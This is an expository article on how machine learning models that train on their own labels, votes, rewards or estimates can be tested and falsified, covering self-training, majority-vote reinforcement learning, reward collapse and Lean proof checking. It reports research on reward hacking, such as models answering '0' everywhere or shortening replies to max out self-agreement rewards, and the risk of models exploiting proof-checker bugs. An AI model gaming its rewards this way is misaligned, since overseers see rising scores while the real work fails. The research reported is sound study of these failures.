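# Testability and falsifiability of machine learning models that learn from their own outputs

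## What it takes to test a prediction, and how a model's outputs return to it

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples and then applies to new inputs. It might take an image of tissue and output a diagnosis, or take a loan application and output a probability of default. Engineers call every such output a prediction, whether or not it concerns the future, and they test the model by comparing its predictions with the correct answers. This works well as long as the model does not influence those answers, but many models do. Some train on labels that they produced themselves. Others help a bank decide which applicants to approve, and the bank then learns about repayment only from those applicants. The data that should reveal a model's errors can therefore contain those errors.

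### Prediction, ground truth and refutation

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual outcome against which testers compare a prediction. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, describe it as a standard of accuracy that people establish independently of the model, such as a pathologist's marking of a tumour on a slide. However, a model can influence the outcome it is tested against. A borrower's default is a real outcome even if the model's score led the bank to charge the interest that caused it. The term "independent label" is therefore narrower than "ground truth" and means a label or outcome whose value the model under test did not influence.

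Philosophers use "prediction" more strictly than engineers do. Pizzochero and Ratti adapt a definition under which a correct output counts as a prediction only if training did not select the model to give that output for that input. Otherwise it is an accommodation, a fit to evidence already in hand. They argue that most successful outputs lean towards accommodation, since new inputs usually repeat patterns from the training data. The distinction affects how much a success should count in a model's favour. It matters less for failures, because a wrong answer on a new case counts against the model whether or not the output qualifies as a prediction.

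The emphasis on failure comes from Karl Popper, who proposed in 1934 that scientific claims differ from others in being falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute them. One white raven would refute "all ravens are black", but no number of black ravens would prove it. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) sets out the main objections, which the philosopher Imre Lakatos raised. Observations rely on instruments, and the theory behind an instrument may be wrong. Scientists can also save a theory by adjusting an auxiliary assumption. Lakatos concluded that refutation depends less on logic than on the conventions a scientific community accepts for rejecting hypotheses, and that scientists reject a hypothesis only when a better one replaces it. Developers also rely on auxiliary assumptions, so when a model fails, they can blame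 the labels or the sample.

Most claims about models are also hard to falsify because they are statistical. "This model errs on at most 5% of cases" is logically compatible with any finite run of mistakes, so Popper's criterion does not extend directly to such hypotheses. By convention, testers accept a small risk, often 5%, of rejecting a true claim, and treat the claim as refuted when the results would be that improbable if it were true.

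A falsifiable claim also needs a test that could show it is false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (Dale, 2022) builds on the work of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that data are poor evidence for a hypothesis if the procedure behind them had very little chance of uncovering its falsity. Feedback mostly does its damage by removing the procedure's power to refute the claim, even though the claim remains falsifiable.

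The evidence needed to test a claim also depends on what is claimed. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by income and debt. It might claim that some straight-line rule in those two quantities separates the people who repay from the people who default. This claim is about a class of models, and a group of applicants whom no straight-line rule sorts correctly would refute it. The bank might instead claim that the one rule it has trained errs on at most 5% of applicants, which a count of errors could refute. Or it might claim that lending by this rule will cut defaults by a fifth. That claim is about the effect of deployment, so records from before the deployment cannot settle it by themselves. One kind of claim can also hold when another fails. For example, a model may be performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data its deployment produces, even though a different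 model would have made fewer errors after its own deployment.

### How much a class of models rules out

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed a precise measure of falsifiability for a class of models, called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that the class can shatter, meaning that some model in the class fits the points however they are labelled. Straight lines, for example, can shatter three points in the plane that are not all on one line. There are eight ways to label each point plus or minus, and for each of them some line separates the pluses from the minuses. No labelling of those points could therefore refute the claim that a line separates the two kinds. Lines cannot shatter the four corners of a square, because no line works when the pluses are at two opposite corners and the minuses are at the other two. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in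 *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, note that lines cannot shatter any other set of four points either, so the VC dimension of lines in the plane is three.

A class with a finite VC dimension soon becomes risky, in Popper's approving sense. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, present a theorem that a class of VC dimension v can produce at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,v) labellings of n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. For lines and 10 points, the limit is 176 of the 1,024 possible labellings, so the class excludes at least 848 of them, or about 83%. For 20 points, the limit is 1,351 out of more than a million, and the class excludes over 99.8%. Dale calls this excluded share the surprise of a hypothesis. He shows that a finite VC dimension guarantees a high surprise after a fixed number of observations,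 whichever points arrive. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of observations there are points on which the class excludes nothing.

In *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, Balduzzi (2014) measures the falsifiability of a class of models by the labellings it cannot fit. He proves that if this measure approaches its maximum as the data grow, some learning strategy will predict nearly as well as the best member of the class fits the data in hindsight. The theorem does not guarantee that the best member fits well, so a class can be highly falsifiable and learnable but still wrong.

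Popper had a similar measure, which he called the dimension of a theory, but its value can differ from the VC dimension. It is the largest number of observations that can never refute the theory, given that some set with one more observation can. Popper's dimension therefore depends on the smallest set of points that the class cannot shatter, whereas the VC dimension depends on the largest set that it can. For straight lines in the plane, two points can never refute the class, but three can if they lie on one line and are labelled plus, minus, plus in that order. Popper's dimension is therefore two, while the VC dimension is three. In spaces of more dimensions, the VC dimension of flat separating surfaces grows with the space, but Popper's stays at two.

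Corfield and colleagues consider the possibility that Popper simply made a mistake. He also treated the number of adjustable parameters as a guide to falsifiability and thought of sine curves as simple, although classifiers built from sine waves with one adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension. Their more charitable reading is that he had a different activity in mind. VC theory describes a learner who takes cases as they come, whereas Popper's scientist searches for cases that could refute a claim. Suppose somebody claims that a flat surface in the space of weight, height and waist size separates women from men. A scientist who has measured a woman at 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man at 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm will search for a woman at 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. Finding her would refute the claim, because the man lies on a straight line between the two women. Dale makes a similar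 distinction between observers who must wait for a decisive case and experimenters who can choose one. This distinction matters in practice wherever a model in use helps to determine which cases turn up.

Buchholz and Raidl think the approach fails for artificial neural networks, the layered models behind most current systems. They object that the VC dimension belongs to a class of models, whereas Popper was interested in the simplicity of a single hypothesis, and that it leaves out how training arrives at one model from the class. Their most damaging objection is that large networks often do well on new data in practice, contrary to what the theory suggests. These networks can fit a huge variety of labellings, which under the theory means a high risk of fitting noise and doing badly on new data.

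So they look for falsification in the learning process. Training starts with random values for the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network. It then repeatedly measures the error on the training examples and changes the weights in the direction that reduces it. Each step rejects one hypothesis in favor of a more accurate one, much as Lakatos required a better theory before the old one could be rejected. They also cite research finding that this procedure tends to settle on weights that are small overall, which they interpret as a preference for simpler hypotheses that doesn't have to be built in. This account describes network training better than VC dimension does. It also makes the result depend on where the training labels come from, because a step that rejects hypotheses for disagreeing with the labels will reject true ones if the labels are wrong.

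### The held-out test

Low error on the training data proves little by itself. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe a classifier that memorises the label of every training example and answers "plus" to everything else. Its training error is zero, but if half of all cases are plus, its error on new cases is one half, no better than a coin toss. The remedy is to split the data, train on one part and test on the other. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. In a held-out test, developers evaluate the model on examples that they kept out of training and drew from the population on which the model will be used.

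Its strength is that it needs no theory of the model. Let the true error be the share of the whole population that the model gets wrong, and the measured error its share of mistakes on n independent test examples. For a model that was fixed before anyone looked at those examples, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a chosen risk δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

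ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error lies within ε of the true error. For n = 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, ε is about 1.4 percentage points; for n = 1,000, it is about 4.3. If a developer claims an error of at most 5% and the model makes 700 mistakes on 10,000 test cases, the true error is very probably between 5.6% and 8.4%, so we can reject the claim. With 600 mistakes, the range would be 4.6% to 7.4%, so the claim could still be true.

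VC theory can give a guarantee from the training data alone, but with a wider margin than a held-out test. With the same 10,000 examples and the same risk, a standard form of the bound gives a margin of about 11.5 points for straight lines in the plane, and no guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension. The held-out test gives a margin of 1.4 points whether the model is a line or the largest neural network.

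The condition that the model is fixed in advance is easy to break. A developer who tries 1,000 models, all fixed beforehand, and reports the best needs a margin of about 2.3 points instead of 1.4. That calculation no longer applies if the developer adjusts each new model after seeing the last score. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) proposes testing the whole procedure developers use to arrive at a model by running it on artificial data that contain no signal. If the procedure reports a statistically significant signal in those data, it is falsified, even if it has performed well on real prices.

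Many models give probabilities instead of plain answers, so testers also examine their calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated model gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. If a weather model gives a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 independent occasions and it rains on 600 of them, the gap of 10 points is well outside the same 4.3-point margin, and the claim of calibration fails. A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones, for example by giving a 30% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on three days in ten. Some strategies pass calibration tests with no knowledge of the weather.

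### Two assumptions that feedback can break

The guarantee requires that the labels be independent of the model and that the test cases come from the population the model will be used on. If either condition fails, the formula is still mathematically valid, but it applies to a different quantity from the one the test was meant to measure.

A test can understate a model's error if some of the labels come from the model. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of cases, and the people who prepared the test used the model's own answer as the label for a random half of the test cases. The model will always match those labels, so its measured error will be close to 10%. With 10,000 examples, it will be within 1.4 points of that figure, and more examples labeled the same way would only bring it closer. A claim that the model errs on at most 12% of cases would pass the test, even though the true error rate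 is 20%.

The population can shift for reasons unconnected with the model. Pizzochero and Ratti trained networks to recognise breast cancer metastases in tissue from one Dutch hospital. They scored the networks by the chance that a random metastatic patch gets a higher rating than a random healthy one. The score averaged 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. They take the small drop as a sign that the networks had found regularities that carry over, which tests within the first hospital could not have shown.

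A model can also change the population its data come from. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, point out that standard training assumes a fixed distribution of data, but actions based on the predictions can change that distribution. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of speech recognisers that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for native speakers and 20% for non-native speakers, who are 30% of users. The overall error is 9.5%. After the non-native speakers leave, recordings from the remaining users show an error of 5%. That figure is correct for the users who stayed, but the model has not improved, and a company that still wants to serve everyone can't tell from the new recordings how badly the model works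 for non-native speakers.

### The routes by which outputs return

A feedback loop is an arrangement in which a model's outputs influence the data on which it, or a successor, later trains or faces a test. Outputs can return in six ways:

- As labels or rewards: in self-training, a spam filter sorts the incoming mail and then trains on its own sorting as if a person had done it.
- As training targets: a navigation app adjusts the arrival time it gave at the start of a trip towards the one it gives halfway, before anyone has arrived.
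- As corpus text: a language model writes product descriptions, shops publish them, and a later model trains on the web pages where they appear.
- As grades: a company uses one language model both to answer customers' questions and to score the answers.
- By changing outcomes: a bank charges an applicant whom its model rates as risky a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, a case of performative prediction.
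- By selecting which outcomes anyone sees: a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, so its records contain only selective labels.

Pagan and colleagues classify loops by the part of a decision system that the decision affects. The bank's interest rate is an example of their outcome loop. The refused loan is an example of their "ML model" loop, because it withholds an example from the data used for training or validation, and they note that this can distort either sample. A sampling loop changes which people the system encounters, as with the speech recognisers. An individual loop changes the people themselves, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. A feature loop changes only what the system measures about them, as when a repaid loan raises a credit score. Lending can involve all five at once. The scheme grew out of research on decisions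 about people, and it has no separate class for models that supply their own labels, targets, text or grades.

Some loops do harm, but others correct a model's errors. In one simulation, an online platform with 1,000 users lost those to whom it did not recommend a certain item, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error almost disappeared over 50,000 steps because users' clicks provided accurate information about their interests that the model's own estimates lacked. These are toy models, and the results follow from the rules that their designers chose.

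## Training on labels and rewards the model produced itself

Clicks could correct the platform's estimates because they came from users, not the model. Self-training replaces such outside information with the model's own answers. Suppose a spam filter has learned from 1,000 messages that a person sorted. The filter then labels 100,000 unsorted messages, and researchers call these predicted labels pseudo-labels. The developer treats some or all of them as correct, retrains the filter on them, and repeats the cycle with the new filter.

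### Full agreement at 80% accuracy

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures error on the training data. Call the old filter f₀ and the new one f. If the developer keeps every pseudo-label, the simplest loss is the share of the n messages on which the two filters disagree:

L(f) = (number of messages x with f(x) ≠ f₀(x)) / n

The loss is the share of pseudo-labels that a filter disagrees with, so the old filter, which produced those labels, already has the lowest possible loss, zero. Suppose it sorts 80% of messages correctly. A perfect filter would disagree with the 20% of pseudo-labels that are wrong, so its loss would be 0.2 and it would rank as worse than the old filter.

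The formula for L does not include the correct labels, so no value of L can refute a claim about accuracy. L would have the same value if the old filter were right on only 30% of messages. If a new filter agrees with an 80% accurate one on 90% of messages, its own accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, depending on how many of the answers it changed had been right. A person could test a claim about accuracy by sorting a few hundred messages by hand and counting the filter's mistakes, but self-training does not include that step.

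Training a classifier on its own answers can also make it less calibrated. Most classifiers output probabilities, and the usual loss is lowest when the new model gives the old model's answer a probability of 100%. A classifier that is 80% sure of its answers and right on 80% of them is calibrated, but after enough training on those answers it can become 100% sure while still being right on only 80%.

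Researchers use the term "confirmation bias" for this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, demonstrated it in image classifiers. They reduced it by blending pairs of training images and by putting a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch. With these changes, pseudo-labelling outperformed the leading methods of the time. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measured the bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and found that it worsened with fewer correct labels. Both the remedy and the measurement depend on labels that the model did not produce.

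### Why self-training can still help

Developers usually keep only the predictions that the model is most confident about. Suppose the filter is right on 95% of the 60,000 messages where its confidence is highest and on 57.5% of the other 40,000, which again makes 80% overall. If the developer keeps only the 60,000, the pseudo-labels are 95% correct. The new filter is no longer trained on the old filter's predictions for the other 40,000, so its own predictions for them depend on the patterns it learned from the 60,000.

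Those patterns help if similar inputs share a label. If half the messages in an advertising campaign contain the word "lottery", which the filter already recognises, the filter can train on those messages, learn the campaign's other phrases and catch the half that never mention a lottery. The new information comes from the inputs, which show which phrases occur together. The same process can also spread an error. If a charity's newsletter mentions its lottery, the filter may label it as spam, learn the charity's other phrases and start blocking its receipts.

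*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces confidence-based methods to low-density separation, the principle that the boundary between two classes should not run through a region crowded with inputs. Part of this assumption can be tested without labels. For example, if a developer claims that messages form two clusters with a gap between them, new messages that fill the gap would count against the claim.

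The developer needs independent labels to test the separate claim that the messages in a cluster share a label. Suppose the claim is that at least 95% of a cluster is spam. A person sorts 200 random messages from the cluster and finds that 160, or 80%, are spam. By the formula for held-out tests, the margin for 200 cases is about 9.6 percentage points, so the true share is very probably below 90% and the claim fails. The same check on the filter's most confident predictions would show whether confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

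### What a majority vote adds

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can use this to make pseudo-labels by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the correct one with probability p, and the developer takes five independent samples. The vote is correct if at least three samples are. The general formula, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for any number of samples, becomes:

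P(vote correct) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.6 this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 68%. For p = 0.4 it is about 32%. With 101 samples the two figures are about 98% and 2%. Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already gives more often.

Whether majority voting raises accuracy over a set of questions depends on how many of them the model usually gets right. If the chance p that one sample is correct is 0.6 for 80% of the questions and 0.4 for the rest, a single sample is right 56% of the time and a five-sample vote 61%. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 80%. In the limit, repeated votes always agree with each other, including on the fifth of the questions they get wrong.

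Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error in the two-answer case. The first is that a vote of m samples may miss the model's more likely answer. The probability of this is at most exp(−2m(p − ½)²), which shrinks quickly as m grows. The second is that the more likely answer may itself be wrong, which more samples can't fix. They point out that a developer generally can't identify the questions where this happens without outside labels, because a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether it is right or wrong.

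### Turning the vote into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to each question, a rule gives each answer a reward, and training changes the model's weights to make the rewarded answers more likely. If the rule gives 1 to every answer that matches the majority answer and 0 to the rest, the majority answer serves as a pseudo-label.

He and colleagues worked out what this does to a single question. Let p now be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If one round of training went all the way to its optimum, the new probability would be:

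p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 60% rises to 80%, 92% and 97% in three rounds. Actual updates produce only part of each increase, but if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving it every time. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. If the majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts at 40%, the correct answer falls to 20%, 8% and 3%.

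They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training on many questions at once can do better than this. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on benchmark questions without showing them the answers, using a vote of 64 samples as the label. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. These scores measure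 accuracy against the correct answers, though on the same questions the models had trained on. The mathematics model also improved on benchmarks it had not trained on.

After training, the mathematics model's single answers were right more often than the original model's majority vote. An account that treats each question separately can't explain this, because under that account training only brings single answers closer to the vote.

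Zuo and colleagues suggest that rewards can be mostly right even when the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight samples give 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The vote picks 3, so the two 3s are wrongly rewarded, but the other six answers correctly get nothing, and six of the eight rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. That figure is only partly reassuring, because whenever the vote is wrong, every rewarded answer is wrong too.

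Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, give a more convincing explanation. Training adds up the changes from a batch of questions and applies them to one shared set of weights. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes that push the weights in unrelated directions largely cancel, while the changes from correct answers share a direction.

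If rewards flip at random with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 30% of rewards flipped, it is 40% as large but points the same way. The cosine between this update and the correct one is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. In tests, flipping 20% of rewards at random left the cosine at 1, within error, but flipping the same share by a rule based on response length cut it to 0.29. On five models, the errors of majority voting behaved like the random flips.

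Even so, correct answers worked better over a whole training run. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote rewards had raised the share of MATH-500 problems that a 64-sample vote got right from 74.7% to 77.2%, while rewards based on correct answers had raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated rewards to fail where a model makes the same kind of error on many questions, as with a common misconception. They needed the correct answers to find out that the errors cancelled, so a developer with only the votes could not have checked this.

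### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy does not show that the rewards were informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including some that were useless by design:

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched the majority vote | 27.1 |
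| Answers that matched a wrong majority vote | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they serve as a control. The majority vote beat them by only 5.7 points. The useless rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. TTRL often brought the team no gain on other families, although Zuo and colleagues had reported gains on several Llama models. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the mathematics model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

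Researchers disagree about why random rewards worked. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a limit on the size of each update that can amplify habits the model already has. One such habit was writing code in its reasoning without running it, which rose from 65% to over 90% of answers. Before training, answers with code had been right far more often than answers without it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two other explanations. One is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems in its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that strong models improve under almost any reward. The evidence for this is that the effect of clipping looks too small to explain the gains, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

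The contamination figures come from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which also compared correct rewards with random, inverted and wrong-majority ones. On fresh problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Crediting a gain to self-generated rewards therefore requires a random-reward control, problems newer than the model, and tests on more than one model family.

### Collapse

The gains often don't last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. At first, the model's accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did with rewards based on correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to produce almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly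 every question.

When the reward measures how often a model agrees with itself, a model can earn the full reward by answering "0" to everything. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that did this, giving "0" as its final answer even where its reasoning steps were correct. The developer therefore sees the reward rise to its maximum as the model stops solving problems.

Later experiments showed the same rise and fall with other rewards. He et al. tested five, including majority voting and several measures of the model's confidence, and tuned the settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and even the most stable one lasted only about 1,000 steps. One confidence reward led to very short answers, and others led to repetitive text. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the models tested stayed stable under prolonged training with majority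 voting. That model, a small one specialized for mathematics, collapsed when the reward was its own confidence.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. With one confidence reward, the model solved 16.6% of tasks after 30 training steps. A model trained on the results of running its code solved 15.4% after 100 steps. But performance then levelled off or declined with every confidence reward, and with the worst one it had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The average response shrank from about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,000 or fewer, because shorter responses earned higher confidence scores however hard the problem was.

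*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces the collapse to incorrect pseudo-labels. Their share grew before performance dropped, and training became stable when the researchers removed them. This is good evidence about the cause, but a developer without correct answers could not apply the same fix, because they would not know which labels to remove.

Some precautions against collapse need few or no correct answers. He and colleagues found that training on 32 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 always did. Training on the 32 problems improved scores on other tests even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. Shafayat and colleagues delayed collapse by training on the easiest third of the problems, and made training more stable by taking all the votes from the original model. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that models learned much less from the votes of a fixed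 original model than from fresh votes.

The most direct precaution is to hold out some problems with correct answers and stop training when accuracy on them peaks. Shafayat and colleagues did this with 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. With that many problems, the held-out formula gives a margin of about 10 points on any one score, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow loss of two or three points. The peak score also tends to be too high because it is chosen as the best of many, so a fair estimate of the final model's accuracy needs another set of problems.

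### Known answers and executed code

For many tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap. In the puzzle Countdown, for example, a player must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression can take a long search, but checking it takes one calculation.

A model can try to use this gap by checking its own work. He and colleagues had models judge whether their own Countdown expressions reached the target, and used the judgments as rewards. This worked much better than rewarding confidence. The judgments became less accurate partway through training, as the model found expressions that it wrongly accepted, but their accuracy then recovered. The version of the model trained to follow instructions did well with each of two wordings of the checking prompt, but the base version succeeded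 with only one. Because the same model writes and checks the expressions, it can repeat an arithmetic error when checking.

Outside checks avoid this. The simplest is to compare the model's final answer with a known one. If the answer key is correct, a match shows that the model's answer is right, but not that its reasoning was sound, since a random guess on a question with four options matches a quarter of the time.

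Developers can check a program by running it on test inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected outputs on those inputs. For example, a sorting program that loses duplicates will pass every test in which the numbers are all different. The training problems that Jin and colleagues used came with extensive extra tests to reduce the number of wrong programs that earn a reward. They note that large software projects often lack good tests. If the model also writes the tests, the expected outputs are again labels it produced itself.

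Outside checks can also be combined with voting. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next and how checking the samples with a tool can overturn it.

### What a passed proof check establishes

The strictest outside checks are in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, using rules that the model producing the proof doesn't choose. If the proof passes and the kernel is working correctly, the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and the axioms that the proof uses.

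This lets people trust a proof that nobody has read. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026). The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. That statement is short enough for a reader to compare with its formal version, while the kernel checks the long proof.

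The kernel can't make that comparison. Suppose somebody trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, leaves the word "prime" out of the formal version. The resulting statement is trivial, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. Definitions can contain similar mistakes, and a theorem about newly defined objects may depend on many of them.

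A paper and its formal proof can differ substantially. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs some tests before readers rely on it, and that nobody had yet carried them out systematically for these papers. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The main results of these papers may still be correct, but Lean's kernel did not check them. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew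 over a sign error had no Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the Xena Project's tests to 26 proofs on its own website. The tests check whether the code matches the claim on the page, compiles, uses only the stated axioms and passes a second kernel. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

The kernel can also contain errors. A stronger model may be better at finding a checker's bugs, although He and colleagues argue that outside checkers stay equally reliable as models improve. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel, and refers to two reviews of kernel bugs from August 2026. Such a bug could let a false statement pass, and a model that earns rewards for accepted proofs could learn to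 exploit it.

Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can check each proof several times. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one under close human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. That proof, which the official Lean kernel checked, rules out programming mistakes in the new kernel's checking procedure, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent. Since the compiler could still introduce errors, the developers also produced a version in another programming language, where the same compiler bug is very unlikely to occur.

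## Value estimates trained on the model's own later estimates

Lean can check a proof as soon as a model has written it. Many other predictions, such as who will win a game or how long a drive will take, can be checked only after many steps. Developers can wait for the outcome, but they often train earlier predictions on later ones instead, as with the navigation app's arrival times. If the app predicts a 60-minute trip and, after 20 minutes, predicts 50 more, it can raise its first estimate towards 70. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. The later estimate is usually better because less of the trip remains, but it is still the app's own prediction.

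### Learning from the next estimate

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay. The value of a state is the average return from following the policy from there. When an agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, temporal-difference learning changes its estimate V(s) as follows:

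V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel, and its estimate was 10 before the delivery and is 12 afterward. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, so the old estimate rises from 10 to 10.18.

With a discount factor close to 1, most of the target comes from the model's estimate. If γ is 0.99 and the robot earns 1 point at every step forever, the true value of every state is 100. Even when the estimates are right, the observed reward contributes 1 to the target and the robot's estimate contributes 99.

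This loop can still correct itself, because each update brings in a real reward. If the learner could update every state at once using exact averages, each update would reduce the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ at 0.99, an error of 100 would fall below 1 within about 460 updates. The guarantee requires data on every state the policy can reach.

### A small Bellman error with a large value error

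There are two ways to measure how wrong an estimate is. The Bellman error is its disagreement with its own one-step update, and the value error is its distance from the true expected return:

Bellman error at s = V(s) − average of [r + γV(s′)]

Value error at s = V(s) − true value of s

Suppose the robot that earns 1 point per step has an estimate of 200 for every state. The one-step target is 1 + 0.99 × 200 = 199, so the Bellman error is only 1, while the value error is 100. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error equals the value error at s minus γ times the average value error at s′, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. If the value errors were instead +1 or −1 at random and averaged to zero over the next states, the Bellman error would still be 1 in size, but the value error would be 1 instead of 100.

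The Bellman error is zero in every state exactly when the value error is, so any nonzero Bellman error refutes the claim that the estimates are exactly right. Claims of approximate accuracy are harder to test. With γ at 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 over the states the policy visits is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. If a developer claims that the estimates are off by at most 5 on average, an average Bellman error above 10 would refute the claim, one below 0.05 would establish it, and anything in between would do neither.

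When the next state is random, a single step doesn't reveal the Bellman error, which is an average over all possible next steps. The mean square of the single-step gaps can be smaller for wrong estimates than for the true values. Suppose a game starts at A and moves with equal probability to B or C, then ends with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Without discounting, the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. These values leave a gap of ½ on the first step and none on the second, for a mean square of 1/8. Changing the estimates to ¾ for B and ¼ for C makes every gap ¼, which lowers the mean square to 1/16.

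When the state is known, a simulator can avoid this problem by returning to it and drawing a second, independent next step.

### Two processes that produce the same data

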